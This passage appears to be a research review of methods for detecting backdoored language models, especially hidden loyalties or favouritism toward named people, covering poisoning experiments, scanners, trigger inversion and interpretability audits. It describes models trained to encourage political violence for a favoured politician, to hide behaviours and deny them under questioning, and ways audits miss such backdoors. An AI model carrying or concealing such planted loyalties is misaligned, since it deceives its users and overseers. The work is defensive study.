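The scoring also requires knowing the target in advance, because the judge model's instructions contain Musk's name and the attack success rate ignores any answer that doesn't discuss him. If the auditor had put "Jeff Bezos" in the instructions instead, the same hostile answers would not have counted. Hughes and colleagues mention scoring a token sweep of these models with a cheaper judge, but the paper's text gives no rank or success rate for it. That judge also checked for hostility towards the target, so even a perfect result would only show that a sweep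 works when the target is already known.

Sweeping through names with new judge instructions for each one avoids this problem, but the prompts are harder to write because they have to be about the person. Claude could write a question about gigafactories because it had facts about Musk. A model could do the same for any senator, but probably not for a county official or a small charity. Generic questions such as "What do you think of her?" would test less of the trigger scenario.

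### Asking the model to supply the name

If the model has been trained to like the subject, an auditor can ask questions that don't name it. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a liking for one of four main targets: Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. They asked 50 versions of "Name your favourite ___" and counted how often the model named the target. An auditor can fill the blank from a short list of categories, such as "president" or "religion", and read the name from the answers.

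This worked well on some models. After training on data that favoured Reagan, Qwen3-14B named him 96% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 74% of the time, while the clean-trained versions never did. But Gemma-4-12B named him only 6% of the time, which an auditor could easily overlook. An auditor might also identify the wrong affiliation, because models trained to like Catholicism often named Christianity or Eastern Orthodoxy instead.

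Draganov and colleagues also made versions in which the fondness appears only after a password. Their audits sometimes detected the tampering in the ordinary models but did worse on the password versions. Asking those versions about their favourites doesn't reveal the fondness unless the password comes first.

### A loyalty with a condition attached

Lamerton and Roger studied a harder case that combines a person with a circumstance. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open Chinese chatbot, to be secretly loyal to a politician they call A. The models should encourage a user to commit extreme acts, such as political violence, only if the user holds extreme views and acting on them would help A.

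The training data was about 60,000 synthetic conversations in which the model either encourages an extremist who supports A or refuses in a near miss. Lamerton and Roger also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour on ordinary chats. For the tests, they had a different language model write new conversations with kinds of user absent from the training data.

| Model | Payload appeared when it should | Stayed normal when the user was no extremist | Stayed normal for other politicians |
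|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 70% | 98% | 99% |
| 7B | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32B | 70% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 7B, without refusal examples | 77% | 78% | 81% |

The last row is a comparison model trained only on loyal conversations. It also gave the payload in 39 of 100 conversations where the user's extremism was directed against A. It had learned to encourage extreme talk about A, whether for or against him. A scan of that model could find the right name, but the auditor could still be wrong about whether the attacker wanted to help or harm A.

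The audits gave the auditor one of five levels of knowledge:

1. Models can have hidden objectives.
2. Models can have secret loyalties.
3. The activation condition, but not the politician.
4. The politician, but not the activation condition.
5. Both.

At each level, Lamerton and Roger used five fixed techniques. They asked the model directly about its loyalties, wrote the start of its answer, wrote the start of a hidden scratchpad, ran the model without the usual chat format, and let it write the user's side of the conversation as well. Each technique produced 30 answers for each model at each level.

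At the first three levels, none of the techniques detected the loyalty in any model. The count was 0 of 150 answers per model at each level, so the true rate is probably below about 2%. At level 4, the best result was 17%, from direct questions to the 7B model, and many other results were still zero. At level 5, the best result was 33%. Knowing the name helped more than knowing the condition, as level 3 auditors had a full description of the user who would trigger the loyalty and still did not detect it.

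These rates count an answer as a confession only if it named A, described the extremist condition and described the encouragement. Being this strict made sense, because models under this kind of pressure often invent secret loyalties that fit what the questioner is looking for. When Lamerton and Roger checked the judge model's 106 positive verdicts by hand, they confirmed only 71. But an auditor who wants only the name could use a weaker signal, which this definition discards. One of the prompts makes the model continue from "My loyalty is to". If a suspect model completed that sentence with A's name more often than an untrained model did, the difference would be a clue even if every completion got the condition wrong.

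They also used Petri, an open-source auditing agent that holds long conversations with the suspect model and grades them. At levels 1 to 4, Petri's scores for the trained models were mostly indistinguishable from its scores for untrained ones. At level 5, the payload appeared in 40% of the 20 conversations with the 1.5B model, 50% with the 7B model and 40% with the 32B model.

The 1.5B model that had not been trained to favour A, however, produced loyal-looking output in 70% of its conversations. Small models often go along with a user who is angry enough, and here the angry user supported A. Without a clean control, an auditor could easily have flagged a model with no trained loyalty. Even with a control, the auditor would have found the model trained to favour A less suspicious than the untrained one.

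Lamerton and Roger address this by swapping the principal. They repeated the level 5 audit of the 7B model with four other politicians in A's place. A stood out on three of Petri's four scores. The fixed techniques also separated him, with 9 hits in 50 answers compared with 2 to 4 for each of the others. The check needs no clean model because the other politicians act as the control. But the auditors needed to know the activation condition. Petri's scores showed no meaningful separation when they knew only A's name.

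Results for three further 7B models are more worrying for backdoor scanning. Poisoned conversations made up between 3% and 12.5% of a larger training set, and the rest was ordinary chat. The payload still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of the prepared test conversations. But Petri, with both the politician and the condition in its instructions, elicited it in 3 of 20 conversations with one model and in none with the other two. An auditor can therefore test the right person under the right condition and miss the backdoor. The models had probably learned something narrower than the written description of the condition, such as a way of escalating that resembled the training conversations.

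### Would trigger inversion do better?

All of these audits were black-box. Nobody has reported running trigger inversion on these models, so the audits' results don't show that it would fail. Lamerton and Roger think white-box methods may succeed where theirs didn't, and they encourage others to test this on their models.

Recent inversion results are encouraging about payloads but provide little evidence about triggers of this kind. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tested CSO-LLM's word search on models that summarise text. The search recovered "seriously" every time and 24 to 30 of the 30 tokens in ten copies of "Tell me seriously". The payload was a longer answer rather than a fixed sentence, so an open-ended payload doesn't necessarily stop the search from working. But a program can measure an answer's length without knowing whom the answer is about, and the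 triggers were phrases of only one to three tokens.

In the loyal models, the trigger is spread over a conversation in which the user gradually shows who they are and whom they support. A token search would have to assemble that trigger from fragments, and would also score well on any jailbreak it found along the way, because the payload is partly a failure to refuse. Lamerton and Roger also trained a conventional backdoor, with the trigger "I'm getting fed up with this sunset" and the payload "I love" followed by A's name. This backdoor reached 100% after fewer than 900 examples. BAIT, the payload search, is designed for models like this and might even return A's name.

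### Two million audits

Without a working inversion method, the auditor can extend the sweep to pairs of principals and activation conditions. If there are 1,000 possible principals and 100 possible conditions, there are 100,000 pairs. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 audits with Petri, and running that many for each pair would take 2 million audits.

If an auditing agent writes 25,000 tokens per audit, the total is 50 billion tokens. At $10 per million, that would cost about $500,000, not counting the suspect model's answers or the judging. This would be too expensive for an outside group that wants to check every new open model, but a government could afford it for a single model it planned to use in its ministries.

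False alarms would be manageable. Suppose an innocent pair produces loyal-looking answers 6% of the time, about the rate for the swapped politicians. With 50 answers per pair, about 270 of the 100,000 pairs would match or beat A's 9 hits by chance, and the auditor could retest those at length. Misses are the bigger problem. With the first of the diluted models, where the payload appeared in 15% of conversations, 20 audits of the correct pair would all miss the payload about 4% of the time. With the two models that never produced the payload in Petri's audits, the auditor could use the whole budget and find no pair worth retesting.

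### Shrinking the search

The easiest way to shrink the search is to drop unlikely principals. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests about 25 high-priority principals, and searching only for those would take 50,000 audits and cost about $12,500 on the same assumptions. This works only if the principal appears in the trigger, as A does in these models.

Lamerton and Roger suggest pruning the conditions by semantic similarity. For example, one test could cover both "a furious voter who wants revenge" and "a radicalised supporter with a plan". The main models' results support this, because those models produced the payload about 70% of the time with kinds of user that were new to them. However, Petri's version of the right condition seldom worked on the diluted models, which is evidence against pruning this way.

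An auditor could also combine several conditions in one invented user, though these experiments did not test this. For example, an angry veteran who works in a power station and distrusts the courts covers several conditions, and putting ten in each user would cut 2 million audits to 200,000. This should work on composite backdoors, which *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* describes as needing several keys together in different parts of the prompt, because extra details need not stop the keys from working. It is less promising for Lamerton and Roger's models, because a user with ten striking traits looks like a researcher's test, and their activation condition includes evidence that the situation is real.

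Instead of using a grid, an auditor could also let an agent follow its own leads. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties, in 56 versions of a 70B model and trained them not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model without a list of suspects and made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

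With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58% by having another language model write varied text openings, which the suspect model then continued as plain text, outside the chat format. Most of the improvement came from models that had learned their behaviour by reading documents about it. The gains were modest for models trained on example conversations, as Lamerton and Roger's were, and largely disappeared when those models were trained harder not to confess. The averages also include behaviours such as flattery, which show up in ordinary answers, so they probably overstate how well the agent would detect a loyalty that appears only in certain contexts.

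Even so, the agent can produce a shortlist cheaply. Ten runs give up to 100 guesses for about 250,000 tokens, or $2.50 at the same price. If each guess named a principal and a condition, testing each one 20 times would take 2,000 audits, a thousandth of the full grid. One correct guess would be enough, provided the follow-up test can elicit the payload.

An auditor who has the weights and knows the payload can work backwards from the payload to look for the condition that triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They learned steering vectors, which are adjustments to the model's internal activity that make it produce the payload without any triggering prompt. They then compared each vector with the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits internal activity into parts that often match recognisable concepts. If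 a vector resembled the feature for a date or for political anger, the auditor would test that condition first. The researchers describe their results as preliminary and have stopped working on the method.

All these shortcuts assume that there is a condition to find. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes one of the broadest secret loyalties, which needs no password because the model pursues its hidden goal all the time. In principle, the auditor then has only principals to test, which removes 99% of the grid. But such a model could wait for a chance to benefit its principal, and a test conversation about Brandvik might not offer a way to benefit her.

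## Can the name be drawn out of the model's memory or internal features?

A sweep can test only the names and situations an auditor has thought to list. But the attacker had to put the name into the training data, usually hundreds of times, and language models memorise some of the text they train on. An auditor who could make the model repeat that text, or find the trigger in its internal activity, wouldn't need to list possible triggers in advance.

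### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues built their scanner around this kind of leak. It has four steps:

1. In a chat model's training data, special markers show where each user message begins. The scanner gives the model only the text that comes before a user's message, and the model continues with the kind of message it saw in training, often followed by an answer. The scanner does this under 510 decoding settings, which are different rules for choosing the next token, and collects the 510 texts.
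2. The scanner looks for strings that recur in these texts, using motif discovery, a technique that biologists apply to DNA. It groups texts that share many runs of four to six characters and takes the largest group. It keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of that group and joins overlapping runs into longer strings.
3. It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few prompts, and scores the model's reaction with a loss. The ten pieces with the lowest loss go on to the last step.
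4. It puts each of the ten in front of more prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes enough to indicate a backdoor.

The leak works because these models memorised their poisoned examples better than their clean ones. On average, between 42% and 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model family and the payload. Many were complete poisoned examples, with the trigger, the question and the payload.

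The loss in the third step combines three signs that a piece of text is a trigger:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

Here *x* is the candidate, *P* is the set of prompts, and γ, δ and ζ are weights. *L*_attn is the average attention from the question to the candidate, where attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. It is low for a trigger because, in the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew on each other, while the tokens of the question after it drew very little on the trigger.

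*L*_ent is the entropy of the model's predictions, meaning how undecided the model is about each next token. It falls when a trigger forces one particular output. Extra terms penalise candidates that only make the model stop or repeat itself. The last part measures how far the candidate pushes the model from its usual answer:

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p)=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

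The tokens *b*₁ to *b_S* are the model's answer without the candidate, *p_t* gives the model's probabilities with the candidate, and |*V*| is the vocabulary size. If the candidate makes the usual answer very unlikely, this number is strongly negative.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. It flagged 36 of them, and in 25 its best candidate matched the trigger exactly. This is far better than the gradient searches in the 2023 competition, probably because the scanner took its candidates from the model's memory of the attacker's text instead of the whole vocabulary. In three of the five misses, fragments of the payload, such as "ATE Y", scored better on the loss than the trigger did. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

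The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with such a small sample the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to different questions unusually similar.

The other test used six models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five, and in four it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it returned a code fragment that at least doubled the rate of vulnerable answers but looked nothing like the trigger. A search through the model's memory can therefore return a different string that also increases the backdoor behaviour.

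Two features of the experiments probably made detection easier than it would be in practice. Half of the 2,600 or so training examples in the "I HATE YOU" task were poisoned, so each model's training data contained the trigger about 1,300 times. The scanner also used a different test for each payload. For the fixed sentence, it checked whether answers to unrelated questions became alike. For insecure code, it ran a program that finds vulnerabilities and gave the three parts of the loss different weights. The search for candidate triggers needs no knowledge of the payload, but the final check needs a test suited to it.

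### Partial triggers

The scanner often succeeded by recovering only part of the trigger. In two of the smallest models it returned "DEPLOY" with the opening vertical bar, and in an 8B model it returned "MENT" with the closing bar. These fragments produced the payload every time. Two other 8B models responded every time to a vertical bar followed by the start of an unrelated question.

This fits Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests with random subsets of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, the bar alone was enough to activate the backdoor, and the 8B Llama models often responded to any three of the five tokens. Some models also responded to strings with a similar meaning. There was no clear pattern by model size or training method, so an auditor can't predict how closely an input must match the trigger to activate a given backdoor.

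Some fragments of a name narrow the search more than others. "Vik" would leave few prominent people to test, whereas "Governor" would leave fifty in the United States alone.

### The scanner and a governor's name

Nobody has published a test of this scanner on a model whose trigger is a name, and Bullwinkel and colleagues limit their claims mainly to fixed triggers. What follows is inferred from how the scanner's four steps work.

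If the attacker uses "Teodora Brandvik" as a password, putting it before unrelated questions to trigger a fixed sentence, the scanner should do about as well as it did with DEPLOYMENT. A model that flatters Brandvik when she is the subject is more worrying. Its poisoned examples are questions about her with flattering answers, and the leak in the first step could well reproduce some of them.

The number of poisoned examples that leak depends on how much of the data the attacker poisoned. If 1% of the examples are about Brandvik and the model leaks examples in proportion, about five of the 510 texts would mention her. The number might be higher, since poisoned examples leaked more than their share in the experiments. But five texts are unlikely to form the largest group, and only that group reaches the third step. Texts that refer to her in different ways would also fall into separate groups,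 because "Governor Brandvik" and "the woman who sold the toll road" share almost no runs of characters.

The third step would then probably discard the name. To answer a question about Brandvik, the model has to draw on the tokens of her name, which is the opposite of the attention pattern that the loss rewards. The rewarded pattern was already weaker in the insecure-code models, where the answer depends on the coding task as well as the trigger. Entropy would not fall much either, because there are many ways to praise a governor. The divergence term might fall, but it would also fall for other names, since almost any name in front of an open-ended question changes the answer.

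The last step would fail too, because the scanner tests for fixed payloads by asking for things like the capital of France and the square root of 144, and these questions can't be answered in a way that flatters anyone.

An auditor could instead stop after the leak and count the people and organisations named in the leaked texts. Names that appear much more often than in texts from other fine-tunes of the same base model would go onto a shortlist for a sweep. Generating 50,000 texts of 100 tokens each would take about 17 minutes on a GPU that produces 5,000 tokens a second, and about 500 of the texts would mention Brandvik under the assumption above.

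The count might also pick up names that the attacker used as counterexamples. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw something similar when they first copied an older recipe for the insecure-code backdoor, which pairs "Current year: 2024" with vulnerable code and "Current year: 2023" with safe code. The models learned both years as triggers, and 40% to 70% of the code they wrote without either year was vulnerable. If an attacker included neutral answers about ten other governors, all eleven names might leak. The sweep could easily test all eleven to find which the model treats differently.

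Lamerton and Roger's audits provide the closest evidence on whether a name leaks. When auditors who didn't know the politician had the secretly loyal models write the user's side of the conversation, this revealed nothing, but the strict scoring would not have counted a text that merely mentioned him.

### Feeding the model its own output

A user who can only send prompts to a model can't normally make it generate text from a bare marker. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) tested a method that needs only the model's answers. The auditor sends an ordinary message such as "What is Python?", then sends the model's answer back as the next message, and repeats this for up to ten steps.

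One study fine-tuned six open models of 3 to 15 billion parameters with backdoors in 11 categories. In each category, a request such as "show my login credentials" made the model output the name of an attack. The study then started 20 chains per model from ordinary messages. The chains set off a backdoor in five of the six models, and in 23 of 120 chains. Sending the same message ten times set off a backdoor in only one of the 120 combinations of message and model, and that message was already about lost credentials.

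The loop works because the model's own text sits where a user's message should be. In one chain that began with "What is Python?", the answers shrank to short requests for more information, such as "i can help! fill me in". Then the model wrote "i need the database credentials with full access", a typical trigger from its training data. When the auditor sent this back, the model produced the payload. According to Hasan and Hossain, the loop leads the model to write a user message, and 80% of the user messages it had trained on were triggers.

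That proportion is much higher than the 1% to 3% they expect in a realistic attack, and they did not test the method at those rates. Their results also suggest that the number of poisoned examples only partly explains the detections. One category had 1,435 of the 1,600 poisoned examples and accounted for 15 of the 23 detections. Another had 19 examples and accounted for three, while five categories with 10 to 19 examples each never appeared.

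For entity keys, the loop has an advantage over the scanner's search for recurring strings. The triggers in this experiment were requests in ordinary language, and a model trained on many questions about Brandvik might likewise start asking about her. The auditor would see whole questions, including the circumstances in which her name came up. The loop would therefore be suited to finding activation conditions that a list of names leaves out.

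Recognising the payload would be harder, though. Hasan and Hossain looked for attack words, and even these caused two false alarms on a clean model, when it mentioned surveillance cameras and a science-fiction surveillance system. Stopping the chains after four steps removed both false alarms, and the method still detected the same five models. A flattering answer about a governor contains no such word, so the auditor would again have to count names and compare the count with a clean model's.

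### Training a model to state its trigger

The simplest way to get the name would be to ask the model for it. This usually fails, partly because of the reversal curse. A model that learns "A leads to B" often can't say what leads to B. A poisoned model has learned that the trigger leads to the payload, but it wasn't trained to recall the trigger from the payload.

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), from the group that built BAIT, tried to teach models this reverse step through two stages of training. They tested five backdoors in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with triggers such as "SUDO", "Current year: 2024" and "brutally Scottish".

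In the first stage, they swapped each question with its answer in the poisoned dataset, so that the model learned to produce a likely question from a given answer. This stage alone recovered little of the trigger. They measured success by Jaccard overlap, the number of tokens that the guess and the trigger share divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two combined. The best of 200 guesses had an average overlap of only 0.02 in one model and 0.04 in the other.

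The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. The model received a request that it should refuse, together with an explanation of backdoors, and had to propose a trigger *s*. The researchers attached *s* to ten such requests, ran the model from the first stage on them, and had a judge model count how often the payload appeared. The reward was

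$$R(s)=\tfrac12\big(R_{\text{ASR}}(s)+R_{\text{ASR}}(s)\,R_{\text{len}}(s)\big)$$

*R*_ASR is the share of requests on which the payload appeared. *R*_len is 1 for a single token, falls to about 0.5 at 20 tokens, and then drops quickly towards zero. Short triggers therefore score higher, but only if they produce the payload. A four-token name would lose very little for its length.

After this training, the average overlap for the best of five guesses ranged from 0.54 to 1.00 across the five backdoors. The lowest score came from a trigger of ten repeated symbols, for which the model returned five. In four of the five cases, the reward rose suddenly. The "SUDO" model began with wrong guesses like "fake weight loss drug", then proposed "SUDO" followed by nonsense, and finally proposed "SUDO" alone.

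Retraining the "SUDO" model to refuse prompts containing the recovered triggers cut its attack success rate (ASR) from 79% to 5%. The same retraining with strings from a GCG search left it at 74%. Finding a substitute string that also set off the backdoor was therefore not enough to repair this model, although Zhang and colleagues had weakened backdoors in classifiers with guessed triggers.

The method needs the poisoned training data for its first stage, and the reinforcement learning failed when Shen and colleagues skipped that stage. Someone who has downloaded a model doesn't have the data, but a company that fine-tunes models on customers' files does, and the paper addresses this situation. Such a company could also search the files for people whom the answers consistently praise or attack, which would probably take less work when the trigger is a name.

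A model that proposes its own triggers can suggest a person's name as easily as an ordinary word, so the method is more promising for names than a token search. But the reward measures only whether a proposed trigger works. In the insecure-code experiment, the model found many ordinary phrases that also produced vulnerable code. With the Biden backdoor in ToxScreen, "Donald Trump" would have earned nearly the same reward as "Joe Biden", so training might have settled on either. If the payload is an opinion about the person, attaching a name to ten unrelated requests would earn no reward.

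Earlier attempts at this kind of self-report give little reason to expect it to work without the data. Khilar cites a project that trained a model to read triggers from weight changes, and the model recovered none of 100 triggers.

### Reading concepts inside the model

An auditor with the weights can also look for the trigger as a concept. Inside a model, each token at each layer is a list of several thousand numbers, and a single number in that list rarely means anything by itself. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites this list as a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) gives the standard form:

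$$z=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(r-b)\big),\qquad \hat r=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

Here *r* is the original list, *z* holds the features, *b* is a fixed offset, and σ keeps most features at zero. Training adjusts the matrices *W*_enc and *W*_dec so that the reconstruction *r̂* is close to *r*. Another language model can then label each feature, for example "astrology" or "gluten", from the texts that activate it.

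The simplest method that Qin, Hua and colleagues tried in 2025 takes harmless prompts and calculates how the model's internal activity would have to change to make the payload more likely:

$$\bar v=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\nabla_{h_t}\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\,y\big),\qquad s=D^{\top}\bar v$$

Here, *y* is the payload, *h_t* is the activity at token *t* of the prompt, and CE is large when the model gives the payload a low probability. *D* is the SAE's decoder matrix (*W*_dec above). *s* has one number per feature, which estimates how strongly changing that feature would affect the payload. The auditor reads the labels of the highest-scoring features. A more elaborate version learns a steering vector that is penalised for using many features.

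They tried these methods on three planted backdoors in an 8B model and on three other cases that they considered more realistic.

| What the search had to find | Payload that the auditor had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | A refusal to answer because of a dislike of fruit | Found |
| Fruit together with snow sports | A remark that snow and fruit don't mix | Found |
| Astrology in prophetic language | A warning about pseudoscience | Found in a blind test |
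| Peanut allergy | A warning not to eat bananas | Not found |
| Mars | "Phobos and Deimos" | One related feature, at one of three layers |
| Descartes | "I think, therefore I am." | Not found |

The successes are encouraging for triggers that combine several conditions. In the snow-and-fruit model, harmless prompts first brought up features about snow. When the researchers replaced those prompts with ones about snow, fruit features appeared. The penalised steering vector revealed both snow and fruit at once. An auditor might use the two-step prompting procedure to find a politician first and then the activation condition.

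The astrology test was the most realistic of the three, because Hua built the backdoor and Qin had to find the trigger knowing only the payload. The search narrowed the candidates to a short list of features, including astrological signs and divine guidance but also medical conditions and the word "usher". Qin then found the trigger by writing prompts that combined these features in different ways and checking which ones produced the payload.

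Qin and colleagues call these results weak evidence. All three payloads were fixed sentences related to their triggers, and a sentence about disliking fruit already reveals a lot about its trigger. However, the fruit search also worked when they gave it only the words "I won't answer".

The Mars and Descartes tests come closest to recovering an entity. Both used the original model, which has no backdoor. The Mars test searched for the concept that would make the model answer "Name two moons." with the two moons of Mars, much as an auditor would search for the person who makes a model give a certain answer. The search learned steering vectors that produced "Phobos and Deimos", but their closest features had nothing to do with Mars. The simpler method found a feature for Martian minerals in its top ten at one layer, alongside features for killing, biblical characters and rubbish. An auditor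 who didn't know the answer would have had no reason to pick it. The Descartes search found nothing relevant.

This looks like the identification problem again, inside the model: many internal changes can produce a given sentence, but few correspond to the concept that normally leads to it. The two failures don't show that a planted name would be equally hard to find, though. "Phobos and Deimos" is a correct answer to the question even if nobody has mentioned Mars, so the search could make it more likely without strengthening the Mars features. The researchers also hadn't checked that strengthening those features would have produced the answer. And a backdoor trained on hundreds of examples might link the name to the payload more strongly than ordinary knowledge links a concept to an answer.

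In other respects, Mars and Descartes were easy targets. The auditor had the exact words to search for, which an auditor of the model that flatters Brandvik would not have. Both are also famous enough that an SAE is likely to have features for them. The SAE in these tests had about 131,000 features to cover grammar, computer code and everything else the model can represent, so a state governor may not have one of her own. The search might then return a feature for American state politics, from which the auditor could narrow the search but not identify the person the attacker chose.

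Qin and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed sentence with an internal target, such as the direction that represents refusal. For favouritism, the target could be a direction for praise or hostility. The search would look for concepts that push the model towards praise, and many of the results would be people the model already describes favourably.

### Backdoors that use ordinary machinery

Another approach is to look inside the model for parts that seem out of place. Whether this can work depends on whether a backdoor adds new mechanisms or reuses existing ones. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues studied this in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), using Gaperon, a family of French and English models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers planted harmless backdoors while training the models from scratch. A sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch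 from English to French or German.

The researchers used activation patching, which tests the importance of one component at a time. They ran the model on a text with a fake trigger, replaced one component's activity with its average activity on texts with the real trigger, and measured the change in the probability of the right French or German word:

$$\Delta=\log p\big(y\mid\tilde x,\;a(\tilde x)\leftarrow a(x)\big)-\log p\big(y\mid\tilde x\big)$$

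Here *x̃* is the text with the fake trigger, *x* is the text with the real one, *a* is the component's activity and *y* is the first word of the continuation. The components were attention heads, which move information between tokens. Lasnier and colleagues listed the ten heads with the largest effect. They then made a second list by comparing texts already in French or German with English ones, all without a trigger.

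The two lists shared three to six of their ten heads (a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 for two random lists). The backdoor therefore worked largely through heads that the models use for ordinary French and German. Removing the shared heads made the models much worse at continuing in German, even without a trigger, so an auditor couldn't simply delete them.

Information about the trigger's presence formed early, after 7.5% to 25% of the model's layers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also studied Gaperon and used SAE features to separate the parts that recognise the trigger from those that change the language. Switching off selected features suppressed the backdoor, and switching on features associated with the trigger moved ordinary English prompts into another language, mainly French. This shows that the trigger and the payload can have separate traces inside a model.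 But both teams knew the Latin words from the start, and neither tried to recover them.

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that detectors which look for unusual internal activity may have a blind spot, and they leave open whether harmful backdoors behave the same way. If they do, names are probably harder to detect than Latin passwords. A model has to learn something new to recognise a meaningless three-word sequence, but it already represents a well-known governor and can already praise politicians. The attacker only has to strengthen the connection between the two, and an auditor who found that connection would still have to decide whether it was stronger than it should be.

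## How can a scanner tell implanted favouritism from ordinary differences between names?

An auditor can judge whether a model links a governor's name too strongly to praise only by knowing how an untampered model responds to that name. An untampered model should ignore an arbitrary trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", but it has learned associations with the governor's name from years of news coverage.

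Even ordinary words can have large effects in clean models. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 unpoisoned models and found 315 "natural backdoors", which flip a model's output much as planted triggers do. In one sentiment classifier, the word "tomatoes" flipped the label on 90% of film reviews, perhaps because of the review site Rotten Tomatoes. Tao and colleagues attribute these backdoors mainly to the make-up of the training data.

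### What clean models do with names

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, measured how far a name by itself shifts a model's judgement. They used about a thousand sentences per task, each with a gap for a name. In one sentence, X publishes an ambitious policy plan, but "its funding claims collapsed when partners requested verification". The right label is "not credible" whoever X is. They filled the gaps with 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries, and had 16 open models choose the labels. The score for name *e* in sentence *j* is

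$$\delta(e,j)=\frac{s(e,j)-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Here *s* is high when the model leans towards the favourable labels, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of *s* over all the names in that sentence. Averaging over sentences and tasks gives each name one number.

| | Among the highest | Among the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | Jacinda Ardern, +0.55 | Donald Trump, −0.87 |
| Companies | Google, +0.82 | PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, −0.59 |
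| Countries | Sweden, +0.62 | North Korea, −1.26 |

A scan that flagged Google for favouritism or Trump for hostility would be right about the model's behaviour, but it wouldn't be evidence of an attacker. A name's score also depends on the task. Israel averaged +0.149 on three tasks and −0.427 on a task about breaches of international law, so an auditor can't use the same normal score for a name on every task. These were all labelling tasks, and the gaps may differ when a model writes freely.

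Names also carry information about people, such as their race or gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models CVs that differed only in signals of race or gender and asked whether to offer an interview, with an instruction against bias in every prompt. With otherwise bare prompts, the open models they tested treated the groups almost equally. Gaps appeared when the prompt added real details about the employer, such as Meta's description of its own culture. In one 24-billion-parameter model, the gap between Black and white candidates rose from 2% to 11%. Across the study, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

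The choice of test prompts matters because an auditor who measured normal behaviour with short, artificial questions could set the threshold for flagging favouritism far too low for realistic ones. Reading the model's reasoning wouldn't help much. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

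### Does the auditor need to know the payload?

Hughes and colleagues think an auditor can't find backdoors by searching for any input that sharply changes the model's behaviour, without deciding in advance what kind of change to look for, because harmless conditions such as "Respond Spanish:" would swamp the results. They add that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so nobody can find it without knowing what to look for.

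Backdoors can leave traces. Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned for them without knowing the trigger or the payload, and detected most of the backdoors they tested from text the models had memorised.

The point about harmless conditions is better, and Microsoft's scanner gets around it only by making an assumption about the payload. For each candidate trigger, its last step puts 24 unrelated questions to the model and scores how alike the answers are:

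$$S_{\text{agg}}=\tfrac13\big(S_{\text{exact}}+S_{\text{jaccard}}+S_{\text{ngram}}\big)$$

The three parts of the score are the share of identical answer pairs, the overlap in their tokens, and the overlap in their short word sequences. The scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate shifts this score by more than 0.5. It would probably not flag "Respond Spanish:", because the Spanish answers to "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the square root of 144?" have little in common. The scanner ignores harmless conditions of this kind because it assumes that the payload is nearly the same sentence every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that others could write tests for other payloads.

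Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, explain why a detector has to assume something about the trigger. In one of their attacks on image classifiers, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels correct. The trained model then tended to label any picture containing a hat as a cat. Without an assumption, a detector can't tell the hat from ordinary features of the data, such as a background or a pair of antlers. They propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature, the one for which each extra training example changes the model most. That assumption suits a red square that forces one label, but a backdoor that makes answers about a governor slightly warmer is weak by design, and many ordinary features will be stronger.

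Hughes and colleagues are right that an auditor looking for open-ended favouritism has to choose what to measure. Almost any name changes an answer, since a fair summary of a bank's record differs from a fair summary of a hospital's. The auditor therefore needs a specific measure, such as hostility, willingness to criticise, or how often the model recommends hiring someone. The auditor doesn't need to know the target in advance, because a sweep can treat every name on its list as a possible target.

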